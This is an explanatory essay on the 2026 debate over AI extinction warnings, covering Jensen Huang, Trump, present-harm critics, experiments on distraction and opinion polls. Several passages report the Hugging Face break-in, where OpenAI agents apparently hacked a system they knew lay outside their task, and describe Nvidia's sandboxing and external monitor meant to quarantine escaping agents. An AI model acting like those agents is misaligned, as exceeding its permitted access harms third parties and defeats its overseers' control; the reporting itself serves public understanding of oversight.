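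Huang's "0%" was a response to Coxon's claim that AI developers believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It covers only that period, so someone could agree with it and still worry about 2040. Huang had sounded less certain when the podcaster Joe Rogan raised the wider question. According to Kundu's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admits he doesn't know if AI will eventually destroy humanity*, he said that nobody really knows how AI will affect people's lives, and he gave no direct answer about Elon Musk's 20% estimate. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan an 'AI doomsday is never going to happen'* reports that he called the bad outcome "extremely unlikely" in the same conversation.

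Huang also wants AI companies to spend far more on safety. In an interview published by the New York Times on September 23, he told Ezra Klein that the Hugging Face break-in had exposed two engineering problems: OpenAI had failed to isolate its agents and to tell them which ways of reaching their objective were off limits. He said that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification, or checking that a design works, and 20% into the design itself, whereas most AI laboratories put 80% into capability. He expects the laboratories' ratio to flip.

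He went further than some campaigners might expect, saying that if laboratories say they have no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down." *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he also supported outside safety auditors, one of the requests in the employees' July letter. Huang told CBS that companies should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." Amodei could have said the same, but the two disagree about whether companies are already going too fast.

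Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism*, notes that Huang has called safety "paramount" and describes the safety software that Nvidia released on September 28. One part, OpenShell, puts AI agents in isolated environments and limits their access to files, networks and passwords. The other, Sentry, runs outside the agent on separate Nvidia processors, monitors it, and can quarantine it within milliseconds if it tries to leave. An Nvidia vice president said the system could have stopped the Hugging Face break-in had OpenAI been using it early on. He or she has a commercial interest in that claim and made it after the break-in, but putting the monitor where the agent cannot reach it is a sensible design.

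These plans fit poorly with Huang's claim in January that fear was keeping money out of AI safety. In September he said fear was creating demand for security products, and by the end of that month his own company was selling one in response to the break-ins. Fear could have both effects, since it might lead investors to avoid start-ups and customers to buy protection. But the claim that warnings make AI less safe depends on the first effect being larger, and Huang has not shown that it is.

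He told CBS that existing rules on product liability and unauthorized entry were enough, and that AI companies wanted relief from them. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They're actually not asking for more laws." He had a point about competition law, because Amodei does want rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slowdown. But Amodei has since asked Congress for mandatory audits, and wants injured people to remain free to sue.

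Liability also works better for some dangers than for others. A company that expects to compensate hacked customers has a reason to prevent attacks. The threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. The threat is a weak deterrent for smaller disasters whose damages would still exceed what a company could pay. Klein raised a related objection with Huang, that competitive pressure keeps laboratories from slowing down alone. Huang replied that nobody was forcing them to release untested products.

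Huang disagrees with most of his allies about China. In an April interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said several times that the United States should stay ahead, yet he argued for selling chips to Chinese developers. He said China already has enough computing power to build dangerous systems because its cheap electricity makes up for slower chips. He would rather have the world's developers depend on American technology than push them toward Huawei, a Chinese rival. Patel answered that Chinese founders complain of too little computing power, and asked how more of it would keep America ahead. Huang called Patel's comparison of advanced chips to enriched uranium a "lousy analogy."

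In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic who discloses that he owns Nvidia shares, sees no hint in the first half of the interview that Huang thinks he is running anything but an ordinary computer hardware business. That probably explains much of Huang's position, because if AI is an ordinary product, selling it abroad is good for the country and scaring customers is foolish. Those conclusions don't follow if AI may become something people cannot control.

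### Trump, Johnson and Zuckerberg

Trump attacked the warnings on Truth Social on September 13 and 14, 2026. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* dates that post to the 13th, while Agence France-Presse dates it to the 14th. In six posts on the 14th, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, compared it to the investigation of his links to Russia, and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He said the country could not afford to lose the race to China.

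He also gave economic reasons. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes his prediction that AI and data centers will be a bigger engine of development than oil or the internet. He suggested that the backlash was making America lose its place in the race, and pointed to Google's €13 billion deal to build in Finland. The deal supports the idea that investment can move abroad, but it doesn't show that China is gaining on America or why Google chose Finland.

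Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant this as grounds for suspicion, but people usually find a statement more believable when it hurts the person making it. His allies Sacks and Huang say the rules would help those same companies, so the three cannot all be right about who would suffer.

House Speaker Mike Johnson gave reporters a milder reading the next day. According to Truthout, he said Trump was referring to a familiar cycle in which the media and social media get "spun up" and everyone hears that they will be dead in ten years. On Johnson's reading, the hoax was the claim that everybody will die by then.

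Johnson was denying something that the best-known warnings did not claim. Even Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is compatible with thinking that people will probably survive, so expecting survival does not refute it. The disagreement is over whether the chance is large enough to act on, and Johnson's denial does not settle that.

Trump's own government treats some AI risks as real. Trump spoke of guardrails in May, and in June the government forced two Anthropic models offline. This does not strictly contradict his posts, since he could fear hackers without fearing extinction, but the posts did not distinguish between the two. On September 19 he wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS," and announced plans for an "AI Force" and an AI czar.

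Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, has been more moderate. He objected in July to the campaign to pace the industry, but Meta signed the voluntary White House accord in September. A person can oppose an industry-wide slowdown for practical reasons without calling the danger a hoax.

### What the speakers stand to gain

Most of these people benefit if AI grows quickly. Demand for AI chips has made Nvidia the world's most valuable company, worth $5.3 trillion at the time of the CBS interview. While Huang has been on good terms with the administration, Nvidia has regained permission to sell some chips to China. Andreessen's firm owns stakes in AI companies, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. Trump launched the $500 billion Stargate data center project, and his financial disclosures for 2026 show that he spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies with AI projects.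 He also faced midterm elections in which data centers had become a major issue.

None of this makes them wrong. Asked why Americans should trust him, Huang replied that Nvidia's success depends on people using AI safely, and that its value would fall if they could not. That is true of accidents customers notice, but less true of a risk that might not materialize until after years of strong sales. The companies that warn about AI also have interests, so anyone who discounts one side's testimony for that reason has to discount the other's.

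A speaker is more credible when he argues against his own interest. Huang's readiness to shut down any AI laboratory that cannot contain its experiments carries some weight because the laboratories are his customers. His case for selling chips to China serves his interest, so it does not get the same credit, but people who doubt it still need to answer the reasons he gave Patel.

### Whether a costly warning can still be true

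The competitiveness argument doesn't establish whether the warnings are true. A town may lose tourists after an inspector reports a crack in its bridge, but that loss doesn't show whether the crack is there. Likewise, even if warnings about AI drive away investors, delay data centers and help China, AI might still be able to kill everyone. If it can, people were right to hold back some of the lost investment.

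The argument therefore also needs the premise that either the risk is too low to matter or losing the race would be worse than running the risk. Andreessen, Huang and Johnson mostly make the first claim. Leamer makes the second when he writes that the real existential threat is an authoritarian government that outbuilds America, and Trump switches between the two.

Suppose caution would lower the probability of a catastrophe by *d* and raise the probability of losing the race by *w*. If *C* is how bad the catastrophe would be and *R* is how bad losing would be, racing is the better choice only if *w* × *R* is greater than *d* × *C*.

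Someone might accept the 5% median risk estimate from several surveys of AI researchers and think caution would remove a fifth of that risk, or one percentage point. If caution would also make China 20 percentage points more likely to win, racing is better only if a Chinese victory would be more than one-twentieth as bad as human extinction. For someone who thinks caution would remove only a hundredth of a percentage point, that threshold falls to one two-thousandth. Apart from the survey median, these figures are invented, but they show how two people who fear a Chinese victory equally can disagree about whether to race.

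China's continued AI development makes caution riskier for the United States, since China can use the time to catch up. It also makes caution less effective, because a Chinese system could cause the catastrophe that an American one did not. This second effect is the best reason to doubt that slowing down alone would help much. But the same danger also limits the value of winning. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes no difference which country builds the first one, and if racing leaves less time to learn how to control one, the winner could still suffer a catastrophe. The argument for racing works only if the United States, even in a hurry, is likely to build these systems more safely than China would.

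A narrower version of the argument does not depend on the size of the risk. Andreessen writes that panic can inflate a legitimate concern until people find it harder to deal with serious problems, and Huang makes a similar point when he distinguishes warning people from scaring them. Someone who put the risk at 10% could agree, and some people who work on AI safety do. But this is an objection to how people warn, so it gives no reason to think the warning is false.

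### How the defenders answer

Huang and Andreessen would say that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Andreessen asks what testable hypothesis the warnings contain and how anyone would know that danger was near. Without answers, he argues, people demand drastic restrictions because nobody can prove that a disaster will not happen. This is a sound objection to acting on every conceivable catastrophe, since almost any policy would look justified if a tiny chance of an enormous loss were enough. It is weaker against a risk that many specialists put at 5% or 10%.

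Huang told Klein that Geoffrey Hinton's estimate was "not grounded on science" and that such predictions were "hurtful" because they might discourage young people from going to college. Scribner (2026) points out in *Enough predictions* that Hinton had called his own figure a "wild guess" in August. Huang added that doomers had a "horrible" track record and cited Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. That forecast about jobs was wrong, but it is weak evidence about extinction, and if nobody can measure the probability of extinction, Huang cannot show that it is zero.

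The defenders' stronger reply is that people learn to make a machine safe by building it and seeing what goes wrong. Amodei partly agrees, which is why he saw little use for a pause in 2023. At a G20 event in September, Huang said that governments should regulate actual rather than theoretical harm, and compared AI to cars, which became safer as manufacturers improved them. Thousands of people died in early cars, but manufacturers could still add seat belts afterward. The comparison no longer holds if AI's first serious failure is too large to recover from.

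Some defenders can also accept that AI is dangerous and still think a slowdown is riskier, because a dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow might count as an existential catastrophe. Andreessen comes close to this argument when he describes China's plans for exporting its system of control. The argument is a serious reason to want free countries to stay ahead, but a weaker reason to want people to stop talking about extinction. Amodei shares the fear of authoritarian AI and supports strict export controls, yet he warns the public anyway. Huang objects to the warnings, but he wants to sell China chips and work with it on safety.

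## The case that extinction talk distracts from present harm

Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both tell the public that it will transform the world. Some critics reject that shared picture, along with the extinction warnings and the race with China. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms.

The best known of these critics study AI's social effects. The AI Now Institute is a policy research group in New York. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. In 2021, Gebru, Bender and other researchers published a paper that called language models "stochastic parrots," programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. These critics are concerned about harms such as hiring and policing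 software that repeats old discrimination, surveillance, fraud with faked voices and images, and poor conditions for the workers who label training data.

### What the critics object to

Part of their complaint is that the warnings flatter the companies. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who say their product could end humanity are also saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Gebru, interviewed in Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), wants companies to answer for harm under existing laws and thinks they are instead attempting "a ploy for regulatory capture". David Sacks makes the same accusation from the right. The warnings could distract the public whether or not the companies profit from them.

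Critics also object to who gets to speak. A 2023 Nature editorial, republished in part by the AI Now Institute, objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the conversation. Amba Kak, who directs the institute, told Nature that open letters by industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation." Bender said much the same after Jacob Coxon resigned. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes her complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle." As an example, it cites a presenter on the BBC's Newsnight who could only answer "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton said that a risk above 10% was not unreasonable.

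Talking Points Memo reports Gary Marcus's view that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting. This is a fair criticism of much of the coverage, because training language models gives a person no special knowledge of viruses or nuclear command systems. But these insiders do know how AI systems behave in training, which is relevant to whether the systems can be controlled. The criticism applies equally to a chip maker who puts the risk at zero.

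The Nature editorial also argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The politics of 2026 only partly support this argument. Trump and Marc Andreessen dismiss the risk of extinction and want faster AI development, while the people most afraid of extinction want a treaty with China. Still, Trump shares the belief in AI's enormous power that the editorial criticized.

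Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, makes the case on moral grounds. In the interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says AI systems already threaten low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people, among others. She argues that if society acts only when the danger reaches the most privileged person in the world, it implies that harm to everyone else did not matter.

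In war, AI can cause harm while doing what its users want. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* describes journalist Yuval Abraham's 2024 reporting that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. According to Abraham, other software tracked when those people had gone home, and the army bombed them there, usually at night with their families present. Better alignment would not have prevented this. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, likewise objects that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out military AI and data centers.

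### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also reject the picture of AI as a godlike machine, but they expect far more from the technology than Gebru or Bender does. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both changed almost everything. They mean that people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and that institutions will shape its effects. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent.

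The argument distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so its proponents expect AI to take decades to transform the economy even if laboratories advance quickly. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan gives the example of software, where AI now writes most code, yet the number of engineers is still growing. He estimates that writing and fixing code was only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, then checking it, delivering it and being accountable for it.

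Narayanan also says in that interview that existential threats are a valid worry and that he is glad people research them, so he does not dismiss such worries as a sales pitch. Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that AI data centers are not really necessary, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want society to make good use of AI. Present harm is also no longer their main subject, since Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they were turning from the technology's current effects to its medium-term future.

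In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a hospital or bank to reorganize its work. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but thought that cyberattacks and bioweapons might justify keeping some models off the market.

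They object that such a ban would fail and cause harm in the process. Nuclear controls work, as far as they do, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, they argue, because its basic methods are public and models anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government serious about containing dangerous capabilities would have to license models and restrict what researchers publish, and it would need new powers with every advance.

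They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand an attack and recover from it. That means using AI to find weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids, paying people who report security flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that automated tools have been finding software flaws at superhuman scale for years, and that defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. They admit that the change will not be smooth and that the US government is bad at the patient coordination that resilience requires.

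David Krueger, who wants a moratorium, thinks AI does have a bottleneck in the factories that make advanced chips. Each side may be right about a different part of the problem. Training a new frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, but once the developer releases it for download, no government can recall it. Chip controls could therefore delay the next dangerous capability, giving hospitals time to prepare, but could not remove one already in circulation.

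*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the forecast AI 2027, disputes much of this. It rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control can make it safe without alignment. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply, argues that events have overtaken some of the original essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. The Hugging Face break-in exposes a further weakness. OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible, so limits on how fast customers adopt AI made no difference.

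### Lambert's nearer danger

Nathan Lambert takes AI disasters seriously but thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to discuss. In a September 2026 essay for his newsletter, Interconnects, he says Coxon's thread spread widely partly because "fear sells," since a frightening story is the simplest and the hardest to ignore. He thinks fear has also pushed people toward the extremes, leaving little room for anyone who believes in AI's risks but does not expect humanity to die out.

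Lambert suggests that the biggest short-term danger could be that AI companies have not secured their own systems. He thinks they watch their models too loosely because they are competing frantically. OpenAI's models misbehaved over months, and in some cases the company did not know about a hack for weeks. Lambert expects financial pressure to wear down whatever caution followed. He wants companies to tell outside scientists more about what is happening, and the law to punish a company whose AI commits a crime, even by accident.

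Unlike Seymour, Lambert believes that Coxon and his colleagues mean what they say, but he disagrees with their forecast. They expect recursive self-improvement to set off an explosion of progress. Lambert instead calls the process "lossy self-improvement" because models are superhuman at mathematics and programming but much weaker in other kinds of reasoning, and because organizations still depend on people to allocate resources.

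A reader replying to the essay used Lambert's security argument against his support for open models, which anyone can download and run. If the danger comes from running capable models without proper safeguards, the reader wrote, open models make it worse, because nobody can require their users to have safeguards. But the break-in also provided evidence for Lambert's side. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese model because safety restrictions kept American commercial models from analyzing the attack.

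### Whether the warnings distract people

Critics who say extinction talk distracts from present harm are making a causal claim, usually without measuring the effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into steps. For example, extinction talk would have to increase hype and investment, and the hype would then have to stop people from addressing present harm. A simpler explanation for the link between extinction talk and investment is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the fear. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from present harm, but it questions whether extinction talk made those executives prominent.

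The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. They assigned people to read five headlines with short introductory texts, all about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

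If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should rate present harms lower than the control group. The table gives the difference between the two groups. A figure in brackets is the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a figure below 0.05 counts as evidence of an effect.

| Experiment | Participants | AI's capability to cause present harms | Their likelihood (1–10) | Their impact (1–10) |
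|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 on a 5-point scale (below 0.01) | Not measured | Not measured |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Not reported | +0.36 (0.37) | −0.42 (0.051) |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 on a 5-point scale (0.22); +0.14 on a 10-point scale (0.56) | +0.07 (0.71) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one result suggests that extinction talk distracts from present harms. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger experiment in June did not replicate it. In the clearest result, from February, reading about extinction made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause present harm. The headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the 5-point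 scale, so participants had evidently absorbed them. In every group in June, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

These experiments are good evidence that people who start to worry about extinction don't stop worrying about discrimination or lost jobs. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" But participants read five headlines once and only had to state their opinions. Months of alarming news could have a different effect. More importantly, the headlines did not take the place of other news. Front pages and legislative calendars have limited room, so extinction can displace surveillance from them without changing anyone's opinion of surveillance.

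Hoes and Gilardi repeated parts of their own work, but no other team seems to have published a replication, and there seems to be none from after the alarm of September 2026. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that present issues such as employment and mental health raised concern about AI more than extinction did. That fits the Zurich result, but an advocacy foundation ran the study, which tested persuasion and did not measure distraction.

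There is even less research on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, reports an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The review concludes that the Zurich experiments do not settle how extinction talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

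The record from 2023, the previous peak of alarm, is mixed. Three of the four roundtables on risk at the Bletchley Park summit dealt with catastrophic dangers, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said that other forums were better suited to those subjects. In the same week, however, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Critics also continued to receive funding. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023. Some lawmakers adopted the critics' position. Britain's House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

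This does not show how much attention present harms would have received if the warnings had never spread. Counting news stories, grants and hearings before and after Coxon's thread would be a better test. Even a clear drop in attention to present harms would not settle whether the shift was misplaced, since that depends on how real the larger danger is. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the Nature editorial, makes a related point in its title, that people should need less evidence before they look into a possible disaster if it is big enough.

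### The critics and the incidents of 2026

Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reported that observers considered the Hugging Face break-in the first real case of a loss of control. Several critics immediately rejected that description. Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, wrote that words like "rogue" lead to groupthink. She argued that people were mistaking a badly designed reward for autonomy, when the AI was working on a task OpenAI had given it. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that the company's account amounted to "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model." In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, described the disclosure as part of a publicity campaign that he traced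 back to GPT-2 in 2019.

Later disclosures make Khlaaf's account harder to accept in full. OpenAI stated in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published in late August 2026, that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks." OpenAI has an interest in saying so, as Klingebiel would point out. But the independent investigation found that the agents knew hacking Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead anyway. A faulty reward also does not rule out a loss of control, since faulty rewards are one of the usual explanations of how people would lose control of AI.

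The critics have a better case about blame. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, discusses a New York Times report that two employees had raised concerns with executives about poor monitoring during model testing. The executives answered that testing had to continue as fast as possible to release the models on time. Marcus wants the board held liable if it does nothing. But he also wrote, in a passage quoted by Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026), that "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse."

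Few of the best-known critics seem to have changed their minds over the summer. In October Gebru still called the heads of AI companies the real existential risk, and in November she warned again about the environmental harm from their data centers. According to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, Khlaaf distinguished real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction in a WIRED interview that month, and recommended established methods of risk assessment.

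Opinion has shifted among left-leaning commentators who had shared these suspicions. A Talking Points Memo writer had also suspected the industry of self-serving talk, but warned in September that people who already distrusted AI companies were too quick to dismiss Coxon. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* went further, telling readers to be afraid and calling for aggressive regulation. It quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators of the break-in, who wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." The Nation also published the article on Lavender, which tells readers to worry about AI that obeys.

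## What the public fears, and how the wording of polls changes the answer

A narrow majority of Americans agree with the critics that people using AI are more dangerous than AI acting on its own. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll conducted in late September 2026, found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Yet 73% of the same sample were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Someone who quoted only one of these results could make Americans seem either unmoved by extinction warnings or convinced by them.

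### The polls of September 2026

Pollsters began interviewing people within days of Jacob Coxon's September 8 thread. Public First, a London research firm, started on September 13 for Politico, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the results. YouGov questioned people later that week for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Ipsos did the same for Reuters, whose report The Straits Times in Singapore published as *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

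Quinnipiac polled next, and Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the poll's dates and sample size. Al-Ahed is a Lebanese outlet linked to Hezbollah, but its other figures match the university's own. The Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, also polled in September and published the results on October 8. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describe that poll.

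| Poll | Interviews | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults, online, ±2.2 points | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| CBS/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults, online | Will AI models act on their own to harm people? | Most worry that they will |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 17–20 | 1,277 adults, online, ±3 points | Which matters more, developing AI safely and responsibly or staying ahead of the rest of the world? | Safety 73%, staying ahead 23% |
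| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| AP-NORC | September | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

The margins of error cover only chance differences between samples. They leave out the effect of the question, which is much larger in these polls, and the effect of timing. All five pollsters interviewed people within about three weeks of Coxon's resignation, and 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos sample said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The results therefore describe opinion when the subject was receiving exceptional attention.

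Poll results also depend on how pollsters treat people with no opinion. In Politico's online poll, 22% said they did not know whether AI development should pause or continue. Quinnipiac appears to have used live interviewers, since its release counts answers that people volunteered, and only about 2% gave no answer to its question about human survival. People who have never thought about extinction may form an opinion on the spot when an interviewer is waiting for an answer.

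Two questions about harm show how much wording can matter. The Straits Times reports that 39% of the Reuters/Ipsos sample thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, while the other half were unsure or did not answer. A week later, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and 53% said harm and 34% said good, about three times the share who were positive in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Quinnipiac asked people to weigh harm against good, which probably led many to choose who would rather not have. Some people may also expect AI to help them while hurting society.

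### Being concerned and thinking it likely

The top three answers in Politico's poll add up to 63% of Americans who see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Quinnipiac's 73% isn't directly comparable because it measures concern, which depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A person who gave extinction a 1% chance could reasonably be very concerned about it, as homeowners are about fire. Quinnipiac also asked only about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, and people can worry about such systems without expecting them to destroy humanity.

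Public First asked people to judge the size of the risk, and the result depends on which level is counted. It found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk, 37% saw at least a significant one, and 17% saw near certainty. The Blaze wrote that more than half of Americans believe AI could wipe out humanity. That is a fair summary of the first figure, but a majority did not say this outcome was likely.

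"Moderate" and "significant" have no agreed numerical meaning. An AI researcher who put the risk at 10% might call it moderate, significant or even low. The poll therefore cannot show whether the public is more worried than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, whose median answers were 5% or 10%.

"Almost certainly" is easier to compare, because it must mean well above half. About one American in six chose it, while no more than about one in twenty researchers in the 2023 survey gave a figure above 70%. The gap is probably partly because near-certainty is more common among the public and partly because some people in online polls pick the strongest answer without much thought.

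Not everyone who saw a risk from AI wanted to pause its development. In Politico's poll, 48% favored a pause, so at least 15% of the sample saw a moderate or greater risk but did not favor a pause. They may have thought that the benefits were worth the risk, that a pause would fail, or that they did not know enough to decide.

### Slow down, pause or stop

Politico's respondents had to choose between pausing and continuing, or say they did not know. They preferred a pause by 48% to 31%. But each choice also included a reason, according to Irtafax, a Ukrainian news site. People who chose the pause were agreeing that AI was already advanced enough and that further improvement should wait because of the risks, while those who chose to continue were agreeing that more powerful models would greatly benefit humanity. Someone who was disappointed with current AI but feared more advanced systems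 therefore had no answer that fitted exactly.

When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 47% of respondents wanted AI companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The combined 77% is far more than the 48% who chose a pause in Politico's poll, but the 30% who wanted development to stop is far less.

The two results are compatible. If everyone in the 30% would also have chosen Politico's pause, the other 18 points of support for it most plausibly came from people who would rather slow down. In that case, roughly two in five of the people who wanted a slowdown would accept a pause if nothing milder were available. This is only a rough estimate because the samples differ, but it suggests that Politico's 48% includes many people who do not strongly want development to stop.

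In an older survey, the same people answered several questions, which avoids the problem of comparing different samples. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, commissioned it a year before the alarm over Coxon. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that a research firm questioned 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel between September 29 and October 5, 2025. According to partial results listed by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until someone proved it safe. Asked about "expert-level" AI, 40% wanted to halt it until it was proven safe and controllable, and 17% thought nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible.

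Most of the support for an AI pause seems to depend on the condition that it last only "until" AI is safe. That wording makes the pause sound temporary, and people can agree to it without deciding how long they would wait. Far fewer people support a ban with no end.

| What people could support | Poll | In favor |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 86% |
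| An immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | Future of Life Institute, fall 2025 | 64% |
| A slowdown, as a good thing | Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 55% |
| A pause, rather than continuing | Politico/Public First, September 2026 | 48% |
| Slowing down, as one of four choices | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 47% |
| Stopping until safety can be evaluated, as one of four choices | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 30% |
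| Never developing expert-level AI | Future of Life Institute, fall 2025 | 17% |

Advocates on either side can find support in this table. David Krueger could cite the 64% who support a moratorium, and Jensen Huang could point out that seven in ten people did not choose to stop when Quinnipiac gave them other choices. The 86% for safety standards is the highest figure, partly because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding proposal when they aren't shown the alternative. But Quinnipiac did mention a drawback, slower development, and only 9% were opposed. Independent standards have by far the broadest support of the policies in these polls.

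The Straits Times reports that only 13% of the Reuters/Ipsos sample called an AI slowdown a bad thing, while about a third were unsure or did not answer. A politician who opposed a slowdown would start with few committed supporters but have many people left to persuade.

### Safety against the lead over China

Reuters/Ipsos found that 73% put safe and responsible development first, while 23% put staying ahead first. But hardly anyone is against safety, and the question as reported did not specify that the United States would lose its lead by putting safety first. CBS News let people express both views. They wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, and they also wanted the country to stay ahead of China.

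These wishes need not conflict. Dario Amodei's plan for pacing is meant to satisfy both by slowing American companies only as far as their lead allows. If the lead turns out to be too small, someone who wants both must give one up, and polls that ask about each wish separately cannot show which one that would be.

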